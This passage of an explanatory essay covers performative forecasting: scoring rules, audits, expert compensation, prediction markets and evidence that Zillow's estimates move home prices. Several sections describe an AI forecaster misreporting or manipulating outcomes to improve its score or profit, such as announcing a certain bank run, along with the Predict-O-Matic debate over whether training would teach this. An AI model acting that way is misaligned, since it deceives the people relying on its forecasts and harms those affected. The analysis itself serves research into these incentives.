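So far, each example has had at most one honest report. Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the AI publishes p, the probability of a run becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The second part is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of these forecasts would be correct. An honest forecaster could publish 10%, after which the bank would probably survive, or 90%, after which it would probably fail.

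Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast of a 60% chance of a run has an average loss of 0.24, while honest forecasts of 10% and 90% each have a loss of 0.09. The AI therefore scores better by avoiding the middle forecast, but the rule doesn't favor a safe bank over a failing one. If the AI can also publish inaccurate forecasts, it scores best by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the probability of a run 94.6% and the average loss 0.054. The lowest average loss it can get by forecasting that a run is unlikely is about 0.078. The AI would probably destroy the bank because this particular response function makes a run slightly easier to predict than its absence.

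Using a different scoring rule can change which outcome the AI prefers, but not for any better reason. Rules that treat the two outcomes alike always give the best score to the honest report furthest from 50%. Rules that treat them differently can favor either outcome. Suppose the newspaper uses the quadratic rule but adds a bonus of 1 point whenever a run occurs. The rule would still be strictly proper, because the bonus would not change which report was best if forecasts had no influence. But when forecasts do have influence, the bonus rewards the AI for causing runs. The newspaper could give the bonus when the bank survives instead, but it would then have to decide, for every question, which outcome is good for the public.

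A forecaster that repeatedly retrains on past outcomes would choose differently. Its forecast would move toward 10% if it started below 60%, and toward 90% if it started above. What happens to the bank would then depend on the first forecast. That is hardly a better reason for the outcome, but the forecaster would at least not be searching for the outcome with the best score.

### Paying for honesty with audits

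If scores alone cannot ensure honesty, a client might investigate the forecaster. For example, Chan suggests, investigators could subpoena the documents of a financial institution that misreports an important economic figure. In his model, a forecaster is more likely to fail an audit the further its report is from the true probability, and it is penalized if it fails.

Adding audits to a strictly proper rule reduces the exaggeration but never eliminates it, however large the penalty, unless the true probability is 0, 50% or 100%. This is because the expected penalty for a tiny misreport is smaller than the gain from influencing the event. In the worked case, an expected penalty of twice the squared misreport lowers the forecaster's best report from 80% to about 62%, and a penalty five times as large lowers it to 60.4%.

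Chan's solution is to pay the forecaster a fixed fee, regardless of accuracy, and keep the audit. The report then affects only the expected penalty, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly.

This works in the model because the auditor can, in effect, measure how far the report was from the true probability. Chan acknowledges that this assumes some knowledge of that probability, and that a false forecast may look just as plausible as an honest one. An auditor who knew the probability would have little need for a forecaster. Audits are more realistic if they look for evidence of deliberate misreporting, such as an internal estimate that differs from the published one. Chan also leaves open how anyone would penalize an algorithm.

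Chan's definition of honesty is also a problem, because it requires the forecaster to report the probability that existed before it published anything. In one of his models, a confident forecast makes an election closer because the leading candidate's supporters stay at home. If the candidate starts with a 90% chance and the forecaster publishes 90%, the chance falls to about 64%. The fixed fee would reward that forecast, although it is wrong by about 26 points once voters have read it.

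### The Predict-O-Matic

The general worry also appears in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 short story by the AI researcher Abram Demski about a system built to answer questions as accurately as possible. People buy shares and vote according to its answers, so the answers shape events. One character fears that the system will push the world toward whatever is easiest to predict, since "a boot stamping on a face forever is a nice reliable outcome". *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, an online essay, lists the ways the story's system could go wrong.

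The essay offers little real-world evidence of this problem. Its main example is the spread of permanent surnames, which states encouraged or imposed partly because they made people easier to tax and conscript. Surnames did make people easier to track, but there was no forecaster with a score to improve. The calculations above support the story's logic better, but they also show that the damage depends on how much influence the forecaster has. In the 60% example, the manipulation reduced the average loss by only about 3%.

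The story also assumes that the system will discover how to exploit its influence. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that it probably would not by default. A forecaster's model of the world might include a machine that makes predictions, but the forecaster might not recognize that machine as itself. It also does not know what it will publish until it has worked out an answer, so it cannot simply treat its own forecast as another fact about the world. On this view, somebody would have to add self-awareness deliberately.

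Other researchers disagreed in the comments. Evan Hubinger argued that training favors simple models, and that a system that uses the same machinery to make predictions and to model itself is simpler than one that stores the information twice. Lukas Finnveden argued that the answer depends on the training data. If the forecaster's predictions affect the outcomes used to train it, training will favor versions that account for this. He agreed that the forecaster probably won't learn to manipulate anything if the developers train it only on events it could not affect and then stop training.

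Finnveden's distinction seems the most useful one, and later work supports it. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, note that a forecaster gains nothing from influencing outcomes while it trains on historical data, so it may never learn to do so. Some training methods also avoid rewarding influence when the data are live. But developers can bring the incentive back by choosing the training method with the highest total score in use. For example, a company might give several versions of a forecaster to different groups of customers and keep whichever scored best. This would tend to select versions that made their customers' behavior more predictable, even if no version modeled its own influence.

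## What changes when the forecaster holds a position?

A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy may exaggerate because exaggerating makes events easier to predict. A forecaster that holds a position has a more direct reason to exaggerate, since it makes money when the outcome moves in its favor.

### The best report for a forecaster with a position

The linear example, y = v + a(p − v), can show how profit and accuracy pull against each other. The calculation is an illustration with invented numbers, and does not describe any real trading system. Suppose the forecaster already holds x shares, bought at a price that its forecast can no longer change. It publishes p, the share ends the month at y, and the forecaster's reward is

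x·y − λ(p − y)²

The first term is the value of the position. The second is the penalty for forecast error, which might come from lost subscribers or a lower score in training. The number λ sets the size of that penalty.

Let d be the exaggeration, p − v. The outcome is then v + ad, and the error, p − y, is (1 − a)d. The reward becomes

xv + xad − λ(1 − a)²d²

The forecast cannot change xv. As in the earlier 60% example, some exaggeration always pays, because the penalty grows with its square. The reward is highest where a little more exaggeration would add as much penalty as profit. This happens when xa = 2λ(1 − a)²d, so the best exaggeration is

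d = xa / (2λ(1 − a)²)

With v = 100, x = 1 and λ = 1, the results are:

| Influence a | Published forecast | Outcome | Visible error | Change in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 100.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 110 | 108 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 145 | 140.5 | 4.5 | 40.5 |

Raising the influence from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the exaggeration by 45. With more influence, each dollar of exaggeration moves the price further, and more of the exaggeration comes true, so the penalty is smaller.

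When the influence is 0.9, the forecaster gains $40.50 on its share and loses 20.25 through the penalty. Its forecast of 145 misses the outcome of 140.5 by about 3%. An honest forecaster with no influence that missed by $5 would have a worse record, even though it would not have moved the price. A good accuracy record is therefore weak evidence that an influential forecaster with a position is honest. If the influence were exactly 1, the error would be zero, and the forecaster would publish the highest number it could.

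Real prices also move by chance. If chance typically moves the price by $10 in either direction, the forecaster's best report stays the same, but an outsider would need about 20 forecasts to distinguish a steady error of $4.50 from chance. The errors would also cancel out if the forecaster held positive positions in some months and negative ones in others. The outsider would then need a record of the positions to check whether the errors tend to go in the same direction.

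Doubling the penalty λ halves the exaggeration, but λ has to grow in proportion to the position to keep the exaggeration from rising. When the influence is 0.9, reducing the exaggeration for a single share to $1 takes a λ of 45.

The model leaves out most of what might restrain a real forecaster. Its readers keep trusting the forecasts, whereas real investors who bought at $140 and then saw the price fall back would probably trust the next one less. The model has no rival traders who know that the share is worth $100 and sell until the price falls. The forecaster also has unlimited capital, so it can increase x without limit, and no law forbids what it does. The model doesn't address whether AI agents would find this strategy through training, which researchers have studied in simulated markets.

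### When the forecaster has yet to buy

A forecaster that already owns a share benefits if the price rises, but one that plans to buy benefits if it falls first. *Say, Echo, Do* (Alzahrani, 2026) models an institution that knows what an asset is worth, publishes a statement about it, and trades at a price that depends partly on the statement. It incurs a penalty for misreporting, and its own purchases raise the price.

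Suppose the institution has good news, and each $1 in its statement moves the price by φ dollars. If φ is below 1, the institution buys and understates the news. It may even announce bad news while buying, which Alzahrani calls a false alarm. A false alarm is the best strategy when φ² < 2λk < φ, where λ is now the price impact of one unit traded and k is the strength of the misreporting penalty. If φ is above 1, meaning readers overreact, the institution exaggerates the good news and sells.

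For example, let φ be 0.5, λ be 1 and k be 0.2, and suppose the asset is worth $10 more than usual. The institution's best strategy is to announce that the asset is worth about $6.67 less than usual and buy 6.67 units at $3.33 above the usual price. It makes about $44 from the trade and pays a penalty of about $28. An honest institution would make only $6.25, because its own announcement would raise the price before it could buy.

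Readers could protect themselves by comparing an institution's past statements with its trades. Alzahrani proved that if the two have tended to move in opposite directions, the price will on average move against the statements. In this model, the trades always point the right way. In a simulation of 300 firms, a running comparison of statements and disclosed trades ranked a false alarm above another event about 90% of the time. Alzahrani did not test the method on real market data, and readers can use it only if they can see the trades.

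The model also suggests that learning may not bring readers' trust to the honest level. When readers repeatedly adjust their trust to match how informative past statements were, it settles at that level only if λk is above 1. If λk is somewhat smaller, readers alternate between trusting too much and too little, and the institution alternates between exaggerating good news and understating it.

### Paying experts who have a stake

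A client who knows exactly what a forecaster stands to gain can remove the forecaster's reason to lie. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain before choosing between the town park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecast can affect the mayor's decision but not the weather. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor chooses the hall.

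Suppose the mayor chooses the hall if the forecast chance of rain is 40% or higher, and the forecaster then receives a $20 kickback. The mayor pays the forecaster $100 minus $100 times the squared error. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30%, an honest report earns $79 from the mayor on average. Reporting 40% lowers this to $78 but adds the $20 kickback. Even a forecaster who was certain of a dry day would report 40%, because doing so would reduce the mayor's payment by $16, which is less than the kickback.

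Boutilier's solution is a compensation rule, which deducts whatever the expert gains from the decision that follows the report. If the mayor deducts $20 whenever she chooses the hall, the forecaster earns $79 in total for honestly reporting 30% and $78 for reporting 40%. Boutilier proved that every payment rule that guarantees honesty in this setting is a proper scoring rule minus the expert's benefit from the decision.

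The mayor only has to promise to deduct the benefit of whatever decision she makes. She does not need to reveal her cutoff in advance. Keeping the cutoff secret without deducting anything would reduce the incentive to lie but not remove it.

Some experts will refuse these terms. If the forecaster expects the mayor to choose the hall anyway, they could say nothing and keep the $20, unless taking part earns them at least as much in total. The payments in this example are high enough, but a client with a smaller budget might not be able to pay enough to outweigh an expert's stake. Boutilier therefore advises clients to choose experts who share their interests, have small stakes, or cannot refuse, such as employees.

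The forecaster may still have a reason to misreport if the client does not know her exact stake. Suppose the mayor knows only that the kickback is between $16 and $20, and deducts $16. The forecaster may still gain $4 by changing the mayor's decision. A misreport of d costs her $100 × d², so she can profit from misreporting by up to 20 percentage points. If the client always deducts the same point in the range, Boutilier's general limit on the misreport is √(2δ/m), where δ is the width of the range ($4 here) and m is the curvature of the expected payment (200 here). Because of the square root, narrowing the range to $1 would only halve the largest misreport, to 10 points.

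The misreport harms the mayor only if it changes her decision. If the forecaster's true estimate is 10%, even a 20-point lie leaves the forecast below the cutoff, so her decision stays the same. If the estimate is 39%, the lie changes her decision, but the park and the hall are almost equally good choices. Boutilier suggests making the penalty for misreporting steepest near the cutoffs where a wrong decision would do the most harm.

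A trading forecaster's incentive to misreport is harder to offset. In the linear example, a client could restore honesty by deducting the profit, x·y, leaving only the penalty for error. But a price responds to every small change in the forecast, so no misreport is harmless, and the client has to know the position exactly. When the influence is 0.9 and λ is 1, each tenth of a share unknown to the client raises the forecast by $4.50. The mayor has to find out about only one kickback, but a trader can change positions within seconds or hold them through another company.

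Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, proved that no finite budget can remove manipulation entirely if experts have private stakes of their own in the decision. In the worst case, the decision is off by at least

(total stakes ÷ payment budget) × sensitivity

where sensitivity measures how strongly the decision depends on the experts' beliefs. A client who pays $1,000 for forecasts from people with $1 million at stake therefore has little protection.

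In the paper's example, a city asks several experts about the risk of a flood and spends more on barriers if their forecasts are higher. Some of the experts have ties to construction companies. If the city makes its spending half as responsive to the forecasts, the minimum distortion falls to a quarter of its previous level, but the city also responds less to honest warnings. Doubling the number of experts halves the distortion, but with the same total budget, each expert has less reason to work on the forecast. If the experts' stakes come from bribes instead, a large enough budget can make bribery unprofitable and restore full honesty.

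### Forecasters who can act on the outcome

Some forecasters can act to change the outcome after they have forecast it. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) gives the example of a company that runs an internal prediction market on whether it will launch a product successfully. An employee who has predicted failure can profit by sabotaging the launch, even if the payment for accuracy is their only stake in it.

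Shi and colleagues studied "principal-aligned" rules, which never reward an expert for making the outcome worse for the client. Adding a bonus like the one in the bank-run example can make a rule principal-aligned. Under the quadratic rule, an employee who predicts a 90% chance of failure loses 0.01 points if the launch fails and 0.81 if it succeeds. If the company adds a bonus of 1 point for success, the employee still loses 0.01 points after a failure but gains 0.19 after a success. With this bonus, the employee has no reason to prefer failure, whatever they forecast.

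Shi and colleagues proved that with n experts, a principal-aligned mechanism can cost the client roughly n times as much as an ordinary one in the worst case. In a market where forecasters take turns revising a shared forecast, each can pay off the previous one, so the sponsor pays only the last. But if 100 employees could each sabotage the launch, each of them needs an incentive not to. Boutilier found that when experts have stakes in a decision, the necessary subsidy also grows in proportion to the number of experts.

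A principal-aligned rule also requires a client who prefers one outcome. The company wants its launch to succeed. But a higher share price is good for sellers and bad for buyers, so no bonus could align a share-price forecaster with all of its readers.

Sometimes the client wants forecasters to make their predictions come true. Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Own Action*, asked how to pay people for predicting their own behavior, so that an electricity supplier or a shuttle bus operator could plan ahead. Their main example is a worker who will photograph a place tomorrow, either by day or at night. She expects sun with a probability of 70%, cloud with 20% and rain with 10%. The value of each choice to her depends on the weather:

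| | Sun | Cloud | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Night | 0 | 5 | 8 |

If the largest possible payment for an accurate prediction is 5, her best plan is to declare a 90% chance of working by day and to work at night only if it rains. If the largest payment is 10, she does better to declare a 100% chance and work by day even if it rains. When it rains, she gives up a benefit of 8 to collect the payment of 10. Her declaration is accurate in both cases, but the larger payment changes what she does when it rains.

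Oka and colleagues proved that a payment rule guarantees that the worker's best declaration is self-fulfilling if and only if the rule is strictly proper. Under such a rule, if her declaration differed from her plan, she could earn more by keeping the plan and declaring it truthfully. They also proved that the benefit she gives up cannot exceed the largest possible payment.

This is consistent with the finding by Oesterheld and colleagues that strictly proper rules do not guarantee honest forecasts when the forecasts have influence. The worker can change her declaration without changing her plan, so a false declaration gains her nothing, whereas a forecaster that influences events only through its readers cannot change its forecast without also changing how they respond.

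A system that trades falls between these cases. If it can move the price with its own orders, it can announce that a share will reach $120 and then buy until it does. This would be expensive in a heavily traded market, but in a thinly traded one it could give the system an excellent accuracy record. The limit on the worker's sacrifice would also not apply, because the system's position could be worth far more than any payment for accuracy.

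### Does a position make a forecast more credible?

Many economists would argue that having money at stake makes forecasters more reliable, because someone who loses money when they are wrong has a reason to research carefully and act on what they really believe. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes this as the basic appeal of prediction markets, where traders reveal private information by what they are willing to buy and sell. In several elections, market forecasts have matched or beaten polls and expert judgment, although the evidence is mixed.

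Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, proved that an accurate forecaster can reliably turn accuracy into profit. With the quadratic rule, the forecaster buys each contract in proportion to the difference between its own probability and the market's. Its expected profit is then

market's squared error − forecaster's squared error + squared disagreement − cost of price impact

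where the errors are distances from the true probabilities and the disagreement is the distance between the forecaster and the market. If the forecaster is more accurate than the market, the first three terms add up to a positive number. It will make money on average as long as its trades do not move the price too much.

The disagreement term also allows an inaccurate forecaster to profit. In an example from Gu and colleagues, a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, the market gives it 50%, and the true chance is 60%. The forecaster's error is three times the market's, but it buys contracts for 50 cents that are worth 60 cents on average. It profits because the true chance, like its forecast, is above the market price, so the profit doesn't show that its published probability was close to the truth. Gu and colleagues also point to a public leaderboard on which every AI agent lost money,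 although several were more accurate than the market.

Their theorem treats the true probability as fixed, so it does not cover a forecaster that can influence the event. Such a forecaster may buy a fairly priced share only because it expects its own forecast to raise the price, so the purchase is no evidence that the share is undervalued.

How long the forecaster keeps the position also matters. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less later, and some publish critical research about the companies they bet against. In June 2026 a Los Angeles jury found one of them, Andrew Left of Citron Research, guilty of securities fraud (The American Bazaar, *Federal jury finds Citron Research founder Andrew Left guilty of securities fraud*, 2026). Other short sellers had already begun changing their disclosures after his indictment in 2024 (Institutional Investor, *After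 Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*). Muddy Waters, for example, used to warn readers that it would begin closing "a substantial majority" of its position when it published a report, and it now adds "possibly all."

A position that the firm may close that quickly shows that it expects readers to react, but is much weaker evidence that it expects the company to do badly over the next year. Traders who have to hold an event contract until the event is decided give stronger evidence of what they expect to happen, provided they cannot affect the event. Unlike a bet on next week's rainfall, a bet on a human decision often fails to meet both conditions. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) describes growing concern about bettors connected to the events they bet on.

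A trader may also have more at stake outside the market than in it. *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, by Huang and Shoham, analyzes a trader who wants to raise the predicted probability as much as possible and does not mind losing money. This trader's best strategy is to imitate someone with very good private information, so other people cannot assume that the purchase reflects what the buyer knows. The paper proposes limiting how far a trade can move the price.

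Early research on the accuracy of prediction markets relied largely on exchanges that limited each trader to a few thousand dollars, such as the Iowa Electronic Markets. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* points out that these limits also kept any one trader from influencing prices much. Some newer exchanges allow positions worth millions of dollars. The early results therefore support the view that small stakes make forecasts more accurate, but they are little evidence about forecasters with enough money to move the market.

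## How strongly do people follow automated estimates?

The best field evidence on the size of the influence *a* comes from housing. The property website Zillow publishes free estimates, called Zestimates, of the value of more than 110 million American homes.

### How Zillow makes the estimate

A neural network calculates the Zestimate from public records, estate agents' listings and details that owners supply, according to Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?*. The inputs include the home's size, location, tax assessments and past sales, as well as seasonal changes in demand. Zillow refreshes most estimates several times a week. It trains the network on long histories of sales and listings, as Zillow explains elsewhere, so today's prices affect later estimates. In June 2019, Zillow announced in *Introducing a new and improved Zestimate algorithm* that the calculation would also directly include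 a home's asking price and how many days it had been on the market.

Zillow reports that its estimates have a median error of 1.9% for homes on the market and 7.0% for other homes. Estimates and sale prices would be close even if nobody looked at the website, because both depend on things like the neighborhood and the number of bedrooms. Once a home is on the market, the algorithm also uses the asking price, which is usually close to the sale price. The small error for these homes therefore doesn't show that buyers and sellers follow the estimate.

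Zillow says its home-value estimate "is intended to track the market, not drive it." To test whether it drives the market, researchers need estimates that change for reasons unrelated to the homes themselves.

### What happened when Zillow updated its algorithm

Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, found such a reason in Zillow's software updates. They recorded the web pages of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021, so they knew which estimate people saw at the time. Zillow's own history chart is not a reliable record of this, because Zillow sometimes recalculates old values with a newer algorithm.

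Zillow updated its algorithm in April, June and October 2019, and most estimates changed abruptly. Suppose an update added $10,000 to the estimate of every home with a second bathroom. Buyers would not have started to value second bathrooms more on the same day. If the asking prices of these homes rose relative to those of other homes immediately after the update, the new estimates would be the likely reason.

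Fu and colleagues applied this reasoning to all the features they could observe. They calculated how each update changed the value the algorithm gave those features, and used only these changes to measure the effect of the estimate. The method is most convincing over a few weeks, because over many months buyers' tastes might change in the same direction as the algorithm, which Zillow updates to match the market better.

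| Effect of a 1% higher estimate | Data used | Rise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | Homes listed in 2019 | 0.733% | 0.043 |
| List price | About a month before and after each update | 0.579% | 0.048 |
| Sale price, at a given list price | Main sample | 0.081% | 0.039 |
| Sale price, at a given list price | About a month before and after each update | 0.097% | 0.045 |
| Sale price, at a given list price | October update only | 0.054% | 0.068 |

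Sellers clearly respond to Zillow's estimate. If it overvalues a $400,000 home by 10%, the seller will ask for roughly $23,000 to $29,000 more. The smaller figure is probably more reliable because it comes from the weeks closest to the updates.

The evidence about buyers is much weaker. It comes from 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, because Texas does not require owners to disclose sale prices. The main result differs from zero by only about two standard errors, and the result from the October update alone could easily be due to chance. Fu and colleagues found no clear effect on whether a home sold or how long the sale took.

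The 0.081% also leaves out part of the effect on the sale price, because it compares homes with the same list price. A high estimate may lead the seller to ask for more, which may in turn lead the buyer to pay more. In the same data, a 1% higher list price went with a 0.939% higher sale price. Much of this could be due to things like a renovated kitchen, which raise both prices. But if the list price caused the whole difference, the estimate's total effect on the sale price would be about 0.8%, ten times the effect through buyers alone.

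Malik and Manzoor (2023) also used Zillow's updates in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* and found an average influence of 0.15, so if the estimate rose by $10,000, they would expect the home to sell for $1,500 more. An influence of 0.1 to 0.2 therefore seems a reasonable guess for the sale price, although the data from the three cities do not rule out a much larger one.

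### Why errors in the estimate fade

List prices also affect Zillow's estimates. In Pittsburgh, the average estimate was about $223,000 just before listing and $249,000 soon afterwards, when the average list price was $253,000. To check that the algorithm was responding to the list price, Fu and colleagues compared estimates recorded one day before listing with others recorded one day after. A 1% higher list price was associated with a 0.539% higher estimate before listing and a 0.565% higher estimate after. This small difference suggests that most of the association came from information the seller and the algorithm already shared, though Zillow confirms that it uses list prices.

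An error could therefore feed into later estimates. A high estimate raises the list price, which raises the estimate further, and the eventual sale raises the estimates of similar homes. Fu and colleagues simulated this with 10,000 comparable homes, each worth 100 and normally listed at 102. After 20 simulated weeks with accurate estimates, they added errors averaging 20 to all the estimates.

Their formulas show what happens to a typical home:

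1. The estimate is 120, so the seller asks for 116.7 instead of 102.
2. The algorithm sees the higher list price and raises the home's estimate to about 128.
3. The buyer pays 102.3, because buyers respond only weakly to the estimate.
4. The algorithm averages list prices, after adjusting them to the level of sale prices, with actual sale prices. With equal numbers of each, the next estimate for similar homes is about 108.

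The error grows briefly in step 2 but falls from 20 to about 8 by the end of the first pass through the loop. In the full simulation, prices returned to normal after about 60 weeks. Errors affecting only individual homes had even less effect, because positive and negative errors canceled out in the averages.

Fu and colleagues attribute the recovery mainly to each effect they measured being below one. Retraining converges in the linear example for the same reason. Strictly, only the combined effect around the whole loop has to be small enough, so the error can grow at one step and still fade.

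The simulation may understate how long errors last, because its formula for the sale price includes the estimate but not the list price. If a higher list price raised the sale price in line with the 0.939 figure, the buyer in the example would pay about 116, and the next estimate would be about 115. Three quarters of the error would then remain after each loop, so the error would still fade, but much more slowly.

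Fu and colleagues also checked whether errors fade in real prices. They examined homes already on the market when the US government declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020. These homes sold for more than expected, given their list prices, in some zip codes and for less in others. If the loop preserved such shocks, the prices of homes listed later in the first group of zip codes should have stayed higher.

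The gap in list prices between the two groups was 4.3% in May and June, 4.9% in July and August, and 2.3% in November and December. The gap in sale prices fell from 4.7% in May and June to −2.7% at the end of the year. These results support the view that price shocks fade. However, the gap in estimates before listing fell only from 4.8% to 4.0% over the same period, and the standard errors of 2 to 3 percentage points are too large to determine whether it had closed. Because the shock began with buyers, the test also doesn't measure how quickly the market would correct an error that began in the algorithm.

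### Could reliance keep growing?

Malik and Manzoor agree that errors in single estimates gradually fade, but they worry that people may rely on the estimates more and more. Fu and colleagues assume that people's reliance stays the same between rounds. Malik and Manzoor instead assume that it rises when the algorithm reports greater confidence, which leads to a very different result.

In their model, a seller's valuation is

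(1 − α) × the seller's own valuation + α × the estimate

where α is the seller's reliance on the estimate. The algorithm reports its accuracy by comparing its estimates with later sale prices. As reliance increases, sale prices move toward the estimates, so the reported error shrinks. People then have an apparent reason to rely on the algorithm even more.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can get out of hand. People think their own judgment is typically off by $30,000, and the estimate is also off by $30,000. If nobody used the estimate, bargaining would bring each home to its true value. When two sources have unrelated errors, the best weight for the second is

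(first error)² / ((first error)² + (second error)²)

People use this formula but take the algorithm's error from its latest report:

| Round | Reliance | Sale price's distance from true value | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | $0 | $30,000 |
| 2 | 50% | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| 3 | 80% | $24,000 | $6,000 |
| 4 | 96% | $28,800 | $1,200 |

The algorithm never improves, but its reported error falls from $30,000 to $1,200 because people increasingly pay what it suggests. In Malik and Manzoor's full model, the algorithm also retrains on these prices. In the worst case, people come to rely on it completely, and estimates and sale prices agree but have no connection to true values. In the linear example, this happens when *a* equals 1 and any published number comes true.

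Under this simple rule, reliance keeps rising toward 100% only if the estimate's true error is less than twice that of people's own judgment. If people's own judgment were off by $20,000 and the estimate by $50,000, reliance would start at 14% after the first report and settle at 20%. A fairly accurate algorithm can therefore be more dangerous than a poor one, because people have a good reason to start trusting it.

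Malik and Manzoor found that reliance on the Zestimate varies with the width of the price range that Zillow displays around it. They point to an update in June 2021, after which the average range widened from 22.7% to 24.7% of the home's value even though the average error fell from 4.4% to 3.4%. They suggest that Zillow's algorithm had been overconfident and that the update corrected this. This is one plausible explanation, but they acknowledge that it does not confirm their model.

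By 2019, Zillow had published estimates for 13 years, and a change in an estimate apparently still moved the sale price by far less than the same amount. This counts against a rapid spiral. But the algorithm had only just started using list prices directly, and sellers already relied on the estimates much more than buyers did. Researchers would need to measure the influence in the same cities every few years to see whether it is growing.

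The model assumes that people do not notice the loop. Malik and Manzoor found that if people did notice it, the problem would shrink but not disappear. A platform could also correct the algorithm's overconfidence, but the methods Malik and Manzoor identified all involve showing the estimates to fewer people. The platform would therefore lose some of the benefit of publishing estimates in order to learn how good they are.

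### Who relies on the estimate, and who gains

Yu (2020), in *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, studied 120,482 homes sold around Philadelphia between May 2017 and May 2019. Sale prices responded to changes in the Zestimate that had nothing to do with the home, and people tended to rely on the estimate more where private information made it harder to agree on a price. This may be partly because a buyer and seller who both doubt the estimate can still settle near it, since each knows that the other has seen it.

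Yu's sample is far larger than the 1,059 sales used for the result on buyers in Boston and Pittsburgh. But Fu and colleagues caution that earlier research on the Zestimate relied largely on Zillow's history charts, which may not show the values that buyers and sellers saw.

*Online Property Valuation, Price Discovery, and Market Efficiency in the Housing Market*, a study from Georgia State University, found that sellers ask too much when the Zestimate is too high. They later cut the list price by 2%, and their homes take an average of three days longer to sell. These sellers are also more likely to withdraw their homes from the market.

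Even so, the overvalued homes that do sell fetch more than similar undervalued homes. Part of this difference may arise because the sales data don't include the homes whose owners withdrew them. If those homes would have sold for less, the remaining sales make overvaluation look more profitable than it was.

A 2025 study of Pittsburgh, *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*, found that the Zestimate benefits buyers and sellers on average. The researchers fitted a structural model, which is a set of equations for how people decide, to data on 4,027 homes in 140 neighborhoods. They then used the model to calculate what the same people would have done without the Zestimate.

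Sellers' profits were 4.36% higher with Zillow's Zestimate, and buyers' surplus was 5.94% higher, according to *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025), an account by the journal's publisher, INFORMS. A buyer's surplus is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay. Sellers who know more about what their home is worth can wait for a buyer who values it highly, and both sides can gain from the better match even if the price is higher.

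The estimate is less accurate in poor neighborhoods, but buyers there gained the most: their surplus rose 9.09%. The study attributes this to greater uncertainty about prices there. The other figures fit this explanation less well, because buyers gained 7.26% in rich neighborhoods and only 3.26% in those in between, according to Rotman Insights Hub's *How AI is making housing markets fairer*.

These gains depend on the model's assumptions, since nobody observed Pittsburgh without the Zestimate. Miller, in *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties’ Value Benefitted Market*, notes that the model treats the estimate as unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average. The model also leaves out bidding wars. If Zillow deliberately raised its estimates, or if Malik and Manzoor's spiral had begun, the estimates could be biased and the calculated gains might disappear.

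### Anchoring or reasonable use of information?

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates or prices to shift toward a number they have just seen. In the classic experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people an arbitrary number, such as 10 or 65, and asked what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. People who saw the higher number gave higher answers.

The Zestimate contains useful information, so moving toward it can be reasonable. By the weighting formula above, a seller whose own guess is typically off by $40,000 should give a weight of 64% to a separate estimate that is typically off by $30,000. Sellers' measured response of 0.58 to 0.73 could therefore reflect good judgment, anchoring or both. Determining whether they rely on the Zestimate too much would require knowing how accurate they would have been without it.

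In a 1987 experiment by Northcraft and Neale, professional estate agents moved their appraisals toward a list price that the researchers had varied at random. Fischer, Hauf and Stehle (2026) cite this experiment in *How do assessed values affect the transaction prices of homes?* as evidence that even experts anchor, but they found little sign of anchoring in their own field study.

Fischer and colleagues studied the values that officials in New York State assign to homes for tax purposes. An unexpectedly high value could raise the sale price through anchoring, but it also means a higher tax bill, which should lower the price. They compared sales before and after officials mailed out new values, using places without a new assessment that year as a control group. Higher assessments lowered sale prices, by about 1% for an average home.

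The effect was smaller immediately after publication and took three or four months to settle, so anchoring may have offset some of it at first. Buyers seem to have worked out how the assessment would affect their taxes and acted on that, which suggests that people can overcome anchoring on a published number. However, an assessment describes a home's past value, and buyers may trust it less than an estimate of what the home would sell for today.

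### Experiments with AI advice

Experts give AI estimates about half the weight in a recent medical experiment. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged the percentage of tumor cells in tissue, first on their own and then with an AI recommendation. Researchers measure this kind of influence by the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

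A pathologist who moves from 40% to 50% after the AI suggests 60% has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average in the experiment was 0.51, and the pathologists' first judgments had slightly more effect on their final answers than the AI's suggestions did.

*Stuck on Suggestions* treats giving the AI's estimate about half the weight as moderate anchoring. But if the pathologists and the AI were equally accurate and made unrelated errors, half would be the right weight. Anchoring would be easier to identify if the pathologists gave good and bad advice the same weight.

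In a preregistered experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants made eight numerical estimates, and an anchor had a stronger pull when they saw it before the relevant information than when they saw it afterward. The researchers divided the distance between each answer and the anchor by the distance between the truth and the anchor, so a lower number means a stronger pull. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came after the information. If the truth were 100 and the anchor 200, these averages would mean answers of 149 and 132.

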